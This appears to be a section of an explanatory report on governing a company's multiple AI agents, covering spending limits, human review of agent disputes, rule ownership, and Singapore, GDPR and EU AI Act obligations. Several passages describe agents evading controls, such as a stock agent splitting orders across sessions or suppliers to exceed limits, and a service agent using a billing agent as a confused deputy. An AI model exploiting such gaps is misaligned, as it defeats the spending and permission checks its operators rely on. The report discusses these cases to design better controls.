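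The obvious remedy is a cumulative limit, which adds up related orders over a period. If the company requires approval once orders for a product pass $10,000 in 30 days, the first $9,000 order goes through, but the second needs approval because it would bring the total to $18,000. If the officer then approves the remaining $36,000 as one order, and the supplier still gives 8 per cent off, the company loses only the $720 discount on the first order. A cumulative limit at the payment system would also have stopped the five service agents in Ma and colleagues' simulated company from exceeding their shared cap.

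A spending limit can fail if the system counts only completed transactions. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports an example from AWS's announcement of Dogwood, a language for rules that depend on an agent's earlier actions. Three transfers of $2,000 arrive together under a $5,000 cap. If the rule adds up only completed transfers, the total is still zero when each one arrives, so all three pass and $6,000 leaves the account. If it adds up requests, the third one fails. Under a rule that counts only completed orders, the stock agent could likewise exceed its limit by sending its five orders at once. If the rule counts requests instead, an order that the supplier later rejects may still use up part of the limit.

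A company also has to choose which orders to add together. In AWS's live product, such a rule counts actions only within one session and looks back no more than 24 hours, according to *Temporal policies*. The caller supplies the session's identifier, and each new session starts a new count. Five orders in five sessions would therefore pass. So would one $9,000 order a day under a daily limit of $10,000, and the agent could spend almost $3.3 million a year this way without approval. Changing one of these rules also ends the open sessions, so a company that tightens its limit at noon loses the morning's total.

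A company could keep its own longer record and add up orders across all its agents. If it counts by supplier, it will still miss purchases that the stock agent spreads over several suppliers. If it counts everything together, unrelated orders will often push the total past the limit, and the officer will spend more time approving routine purchases. Rules that depend on history are also harder to check. InfoQ notes that AWS's tools for proving that ordinary Cedar rules don't conflict can't analyse history-dependent ones.

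Even an accurate total doesn't show whether three months of stock is a sensible amount to hold. The stock agent still gains from larger orders and the cash agent from smaller ones, so somebody has to judge the order itself.

### The cost of asking a person

An organisation can afford to have a person settle its agents' disagreements over a few large purchases, but there can be many refund disputes. If a shop receives 10,000 claims a day and its agents disagree about 6 per cent of them, a person has to review 600. At eight minutes each, that takes 80 hours a day, or ten people working eight-hour shifts without a break. At $30 an hour, this costs $2,400 a day, or $4 a dispute.

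This is worthwhile only if the reviewers are right often enough. Suppose every disputed claim is for $120 and 70 per cent are honest. Paying them all costs the shop $21,600 a day in fraud. Refusing them all costs $75,600 a day, because the shop loses $180 for each honest customer it refuses. Reviewing them all costs $2,400 a day, which would be the only cost if the reviewers were always right. If they are right 80 per cent of the time, their mistakes add $19,440, bringing the total to $21,840, slightly more than paying every claim without review.

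A reviewer who sees only the account history may not reach 80 per cent, because nobody at the shop knows whether the parcel arrived. People who approve requests all day may also stop reading them carefully, which AWS calls "approval fatigue".

The shop could save time by reviewing only the costly disputes. If 90 of the 600 are for more than $200, reviewing those takes 12 hours. But the size of a claim reliably indicates the cost of a mistake only if the shop pays unreviewed claims by default, because it then loses the full amount of any fraudulent claim. If it refuses them by default, it risks turning away honest customers, and each one costs it $180 whether the claim is for $20 or $720. In that case it should review the disputes least likely to be fraudulent. A fixed cut-off also encourages claims of $199, just as a $10,000 approval limit encourages orders of $9,999.

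A random sample is better for checking whether the default is right. Reviewing one dispute in ten takes eight hours a day and gives 300 results in five days. If 70 per cent of those claims are honest, the true share for all disputes is probably within about five percentage points of that. With these costs, paying is the better default whenever more than 40 per cent are honest. A shop using deny-overrides would learn within a week that it could save about $54,000 a day by paying disputed claims instead.

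| What people review | Hours a day | What the shop learns |
|---|---|---|
| All 600 disputes | 80 | How often each agent is right when they disagree, even for less common kinds of claim |
| The 90 disputes above $200 | 12 | How well the agents judge large claims, but nothing about small ones |
| A random 60 disputes | 8 | Which agent should usually prevail, with little detail about particular kinds of claim |

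These lessons depend on the accuracy of the reviewers' verdicts, and sampling gives the shop time to review each claim thoroughly. Spending 40 minutes on each of the 60 claims, including time to obtain the courier's records, takes 40 hours a day, half as long as a quick look at every dispute. The shop could also review the disputes where a mistake would cost most, plus a random sample of the rest. It would have to keep the two sets of results separate, because the expensive cases aren't typical.

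If the fraud agent becomes stricter, the share of claims in dispute could rise to 9 per cent, and reviewing them all would take 120 hours a day. The queue would grow unless the shop hired more people. The payment system needs a default for claims that no reviewer reaches, as it does when an agent crashes.

Reviewing only disputed claims misses any mistake both agents agree on. If the agents are wrong together about 1 per cent of the other 9,400 claims, 94 mistakes a day go unreviewed. Adding 40 random undisputed claims to the daily sample would take another five hours and 20 minutes a day and would find about two of these mistakes in a five-day week. That is too few to measure the error rate precisely, but enough to reveal a large rise over a few weeks.

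## Who sets the priority and who answers for the result

A payment system can enforce a priority rule only after somebody has chosen one, and that choice largely decides what happens to the shop's customer with the $120 claim. (The shop and its figures are still invented.)

Companies can easily confuse four responsibilities. The first is ranking the objectives, for instance by deciding how much worse it is to refuse an honest customer than to pay a fraudster. The second is turning that ranking into thresholds and software settings. The third is deciding whether to override the rule in a particular case, and the fourth is answering the customer who complains.

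If nobody separates these decisions, the shop can end up with a policy that no one chose. Suppose the finance director says fraud losses must come down, an engineer gives the fraud agent a veto because that looks like the safest setting, and a service manager pays the customers who complain loudest. The shop then refuses claims with a fraud probability above 0.2 unless the customer complains loudly, and the complaints team can't explain why.

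### Who should rank the objectives

Department heads know the most about the costs. The head of customer service knows how many refused customers stop buying, and the head of fraud knows which claims turn out to be false. But each is responsible for only some of the costs, which is why the two agents have thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9. If the two heads agree on the midpoint, the shop refuses claims above 0.55, which is close to the right figure of 0.6 only by luck. Using the midpoint also rewards the department that starts from the more extreme position. If the fraud department ignored the cost of refusing honest customers, its threshold would be 0 and the midpoint 0.45, although the shop's real costs would be the same.

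A central AI team can read both agents' instructions and put one rule in the payment system, where neither agent can bypass it. However, its engineers have no special knowledge of what an honest customer is worth. If nobody tells them, they still have to pick a default, and their choice becomes company policy. The team may also have its own performance measure, such as the share of claims handled without a person, which gives it a reason to avoid sending doubtful cases to human review.

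Letting the risk or compliance function set the priority takes the decision away from both departments, and its staff know which options the law rules out. A UK bank, for example, cannot refuse to reimburse most scam victims. But compliance staff have reason to lean towards refusal, because people tend to blame them for a fraud that got through and seldom for an honest customer who left. The Three Lines Model (2020) of the Institute of Internal Auditors, a common template for dividing such duties, makes managers responsible for the risks they take and has a risk function advise and challenge them. A risk function that wrote the rule would lose some of its independence, because it would have to challenge its own work.

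The board is responsible for the whole company, so it has the least reason to ignore either cost, and both department heads have to accept its ruling. But directors who meet a few times a year are far from the details, and may approve a statement such as "customers come first, within prudent fraud controls", which each department can quote in its own favour. They do better when asked for a number. If they decide that refusing an honest $120 claim is one and a half times as bad as paying a fraudulent one, the threshold is 1.5/(1.5 + 1) = 0.6. If they decide it is three times as bad, the threshold is 0.75.

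Most companies probably don't need the board to set each ranking. The best owner is usually the most junior manager responsible for both departments' results, perhaps a chief operating officer, because a loss in either department counts against that manager. The department heads would supply the figures, the AI team would write the rules, and the risk function would check them against the law and the results. The board would set outer limits and review any ranking with large consequences, such as Meta's reported limit on the revenue that scam enforcement could cost.

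In a small shop, the owner may make all four decisions. Writing the ranking down separately from the software settings is still worthwhile, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a wrong refusal came from a bad policy or a coding mistake.

Overrides can also change the policy without anyone noticing. Suppose the rule refuses 100 claims a week, and a service manager pays 40 of them after complaints. If most of those 40 customers were honest, the rule is probably too strict and its owner should change it for everyone, including customers who never complain. If most were dishonest, the manager is giving money away. The person who can override the rule therefore shouldn't be scored on either agent's measure, and the owner of the ranking should see how often and why that person does so. Whoever answers the customer also needs this power, or quick access to someone who has it, to be able to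 do more than apologise.

### Four practices for a company that controls all its agents

The Gradient Institute's August 2026 study for the Australian government, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, describes much of what such an arrangement needs. The institute sorts systems of agents by how much common governance they have. Under "singular governance", one organisation governs every agent, sets the agents' objectives and permissions, and controls the systems they work in. Under federated governance, several organisations' agents share an environment under agreed rules. In open environments, there is no central authority.

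The shop governs both of its agents, even if it rents one from a supplier. If a customer sends their own agent to argue about the refund, the shop no longer governs every agent involved.

The institute focuses on four practices that become harder when agents interact. The first, attribution, means working out which agent caused an outcome and which person or team is responsible for it. The shop needs a log of the whole chain of actions, a separate identity for each running copy of an agent, and a named owner for each identity. Sometimes no single step is decisive, as in the shop's loop of holds and goodwill credits. The institute concludes that such harm is attributable to the agents jointly, and suggests attaching accountability to roles that the company defines in advance, such as the owner of a system or of a control.

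Authorisation means ensuring that each agent acts with a mandate from its principal. When there are several agents, one that lacks a permission can ask another that has it to act instead. Security engineers call this weakness the "confused deputy" problem. A service agent that can't lift a hold might ask a billing agent to reissue the payment, and the billing agent might assume somebody had approved the request. The institute's remedy is to check authority again at every privileged action and to pass on only the permissions the task requires.

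Oversight requires people who can follow what agents are doing and stop them. The institute recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and slowing or pausing agents when the queue exceeds it. It also recommends planting known errors among the cases to see how many the reviewers catch. If the shop plants 50 wrong refusals over a month and reviewers catch 30, they are missing about two in five errors of that kind.

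Evaluation means testing the agents together, in the arrangement the company will deploy, because agents that are safe individually can still fail as a group. As a rule of thumb for the gap between tests and real use, Reid and colleagues (2025) multiply the failure rate in simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when there is less reason to trust the simulation. If the shop's agents contradict each other on 2 per cent of simulated claims and the shop chooses a factor of 3, it should prepare for contradictions on 6 per cent of real claims.

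### A conflict without an owner

These practices help a company find out what happened and stop it, but none of them ranks the objectives. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* covers miscoordination between agents and the spread of errors, false beliefs and private data in its chapter on singular governance. It introduces misaligned incentives with federated governance, and its conclusion describes failures of that kind as having no counterpart within one organisation.

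That is hard to reconcile with the same institute's work a year earlier, in which Reid and colleagues included conflicts between business units of one organisation, such as the one between the stock agent and the cash agent.

The 2026 study narrows the gap by broadening "organisation", in its chapter on federated governance, to mean any unit with governing authority, including a division or a team. One of the chapter's examples is a single organisation whose agents use up their shared credits for an outside software service, stalling every agent's task. A company can therefore treat its fraud and service departments as two organisations and borrow the controls meant for separate firms. These include standards of conduct, quotas and a clause that settles in advance how to resolve disputes, so that two departments can't block a remedy by each insisting that its own agent behaved correctly.

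A company that controls all its agents will naturally follow the advice on singular governance and name an owner for each one. It makes the head of fraud responsible for one agent and the head of customer service responsible for the other. Each can then account fully for their own agent, but the company could easily miss that nobody is accountable for the customer being promised $120 and then refused it. The 2025 study doesn't offer advice on this gap, because it identifies and analyses risks and leaves their treatment mostly to each organisation.

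The simplest fix is to name an owner for the rule that connects the two agents, as well as one for each agent. The rule's owner should rank the objectives, since the two department heads have already shown that they would write different rules.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government launched a national framework for AI agents at Davos on 22 January 2026. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates the country's digital sector, developed it from a more general 2020 framework. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as guidance that recommends technical and non-technical measures.

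Compliance with Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework covers every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, whether it builds them or uses someone else's, so it applies to a shop that rents its fraud agent.

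Under the guidance, organisations should assess and limit the risks before they deploy an agent, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and help users act responsibly. For the shop, limiting the risks might mean letting the service agent grant small credits but not lift holds, and making people accountable might mean requiring a person to approve any refund above $500.

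IMDA updated the framework on 20 May 2026 after industry feedback. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports new best practices and case studies, including some on multi-agent systems, third-party agents and automation bias (people's tendency to trust automated output too readily).

The four parts deal mainly with responsibility for agents. A service agent and a fraud agent could both have sensible limits and accountable owners and still reach opposite decisions on the same refund. It is less clear whether the May update's guidance on multi-agent systems covers conflicting objectives or only garbled handovers between agents. Either way, a national framework for every industry is unlikely to specify how many honest customers a shop may refuse to stop one fraud.

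### A chatbot and a web page that disagreed

Courts and tribunals can hold a company responsible without working out which of its systems was at fault. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian case about a chatbot. The chatbot contradicted an ordinary web page, so this wasn't a conflict between two agents, and the decision doesn't establish whether the chatbot used a language model.

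In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt looked for flights between Vancouver and Toronto on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot told him that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of his ticket being issued, even if he had already travelled. The reply linked to a page on the same site which said that the airline didn't give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that it had also given him the link.

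Moffatt took his claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

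Rivers decided the case on negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly told him something untrue or misleading, that he reasonably relied on it, and that he lost money as a result. Rivers found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline argued that the correct information was on its website, but Rivers said it hadn't explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He also accepted that Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute if he had known he would have to pay the full fare.

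Air Canada had to pay $812.02 in Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

The decision doesn't bind any court or other members of the same tribunal, though they may find it persuasive. Air Canada's defence was also weak. The airline relied on its contract terms without producing the relevant part, and it gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. A company that produced stronger evidence, or whose chatbot gave a clear warning, might do better.

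The reasoning still applies well to the shop. If the service agent writes that a refund is on its way and the fraud agent freezes the money, the shop has told the customer two different things, and it would struggle to argue that the customer should have known which agent to believe. But a claim like Moffatt's also requires a loss caused by relying on the message. A customer who bought a replacement because the refund seemed certain has a stronger claim of this kind than one who merely waited, although the shop may owe both the refund under the contract of sale. The simplest protection is to send no approval until the payment system has combined both agents' answers.

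### Automated refusals under the GDPR

Moffatt had to prove a loss before he could recover anything. In the European Union, people can also object to the way a company reached its decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

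A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person contest the decision, give their point of view and have a human intervene. A law that authorises the decision must provide suitable safeguards. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision that Article 22 covers, and fraud monitoring as an example of what a law may authorise.

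Whether refusing a $120 refund affects someone significantly enough for the rule to apply is debatable. The case is much stronger for freezing a bank account. But a decision about a small sum may still fall under the rule. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in February 2025, began when a mobile operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The dispute before the Court was about the explanation she was entitled to, so the judgment doesn't establish that €10 a month is always enough.

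The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. Giving her a mathematical formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court has to weigh the company's interest against the person's. A fraud department is likely to raise a similar objection, because a full explanation could help fraudsters.

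A company can't avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who clicks "confirm". Europe's data-protection regulators say in their guidance that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this kind of test to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud, and found that human involvement in those decisions was little more than symbolic. A review could also fail the test if the reviewer has too many disputes to read properly. If the fraud agent refuses a claim and an arbiter agent upholds the refusal, the decision is still solely automated because no human took part.

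A supplier may also have duties of its own. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score was itself a decision where a lender relied heavily on it. If a shop almost always follows the score of a fraud agent it rents, the same argument could apply to the agent's supplier.

The rules are becoming looser in places. The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows more automated decisions but keeps people's rights to contest significant ones and to have a human intervene. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make it easier for companies to rely on the contract exception.

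### Fraud detection under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) reserves its heavier duties for uses of AI it classes as high-risk. Its list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but exempts those that detect financial fraud. A bank's fraud agent therefore isn't high-risk merely because it scores customers, and a shop's refund decisions aren't on the list.

The exception depends on the system's purpose. If the bank reuses its fraud score to decide who gets a loan, it is assessing creditworthiness, and the heavier duties apply. The exception does not affect the GDPR, so a customer whose account a fraud agent has frozen may still be able to contest the decision under Article 22.

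An organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people if it helps make decisions about them. Someone who receives a significant adverse decision can also ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The high-risk rules for listed uses such as credit scoring were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A lighter duty does apply to the shop's service agent if it deals with people in the EU. Since 2 August 2026, developers of such agents have had to design them so that people know they are dealing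 with AI, unless that is obvious.

### What a decision record needs

A customer who challenges a refusal may want to know what the shop decided, whether it followed its own rule, or who can change that rule. The shop can answer only if it kept the right information when it made the decision. This is an invented record for the $120 claim.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Service agent's verdict | Pay, because the courier's photograph shows the wrong door |
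| Fraud agent's verdict | Refuse, with a 65 per cent chance of fraud because of two recent credits |
| Rule applied | Version 14, which refuses claims above 60 per cent |
| Owner of the rule | Chief operating officer, who approved it on 3 March |
| Override | None |
| Message to the customer | Refusal at 10.42, with a way to ask for a person |

Suppose the customer asks for a human review. The reviewer finds in the account history that one of the two credits was a goodwill payment made after the fraud agent's own earlier hold. Without that credit, the agent's estimate falls to 50 per cent, so the shop should pay. The reviewer can also give the kind of explanation the Court of Justice described, by telling the customer that the refusal depended on a credit the shop should have ignored.

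If the shop had kept only the words "refused, fraud risk", the reviewer would have had to run both agents again. The agents might answer differently the second time, since language models often reach different outcomes on the same disputed return. The record therefore needs the data each agent used and the versions of its model and instructions. An agent's stated reasons are worth keeping too, but the reviewer should check them against the data.

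The owner's name matters when the customer accepts the facts but objects to the rule. A reviewer can't decide that 60 per cent is too low, but the chief operating officer can, and several similar complaints would be a reason to reconsider the figure. If someone overrides the rule, their name and reason should be added to the record without changing the original verdicts, so that it still shows that the agents disagreed.

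The shop should keep these records for as long as a customer can still bring a claim, which may be much longer than the AI Act's six months. It can't keep everything indefinitely, because the GDPR limits how long a company may store personal data. The payment system should write the record when it pays or refuses, since each agent can report only its own part of the decision.
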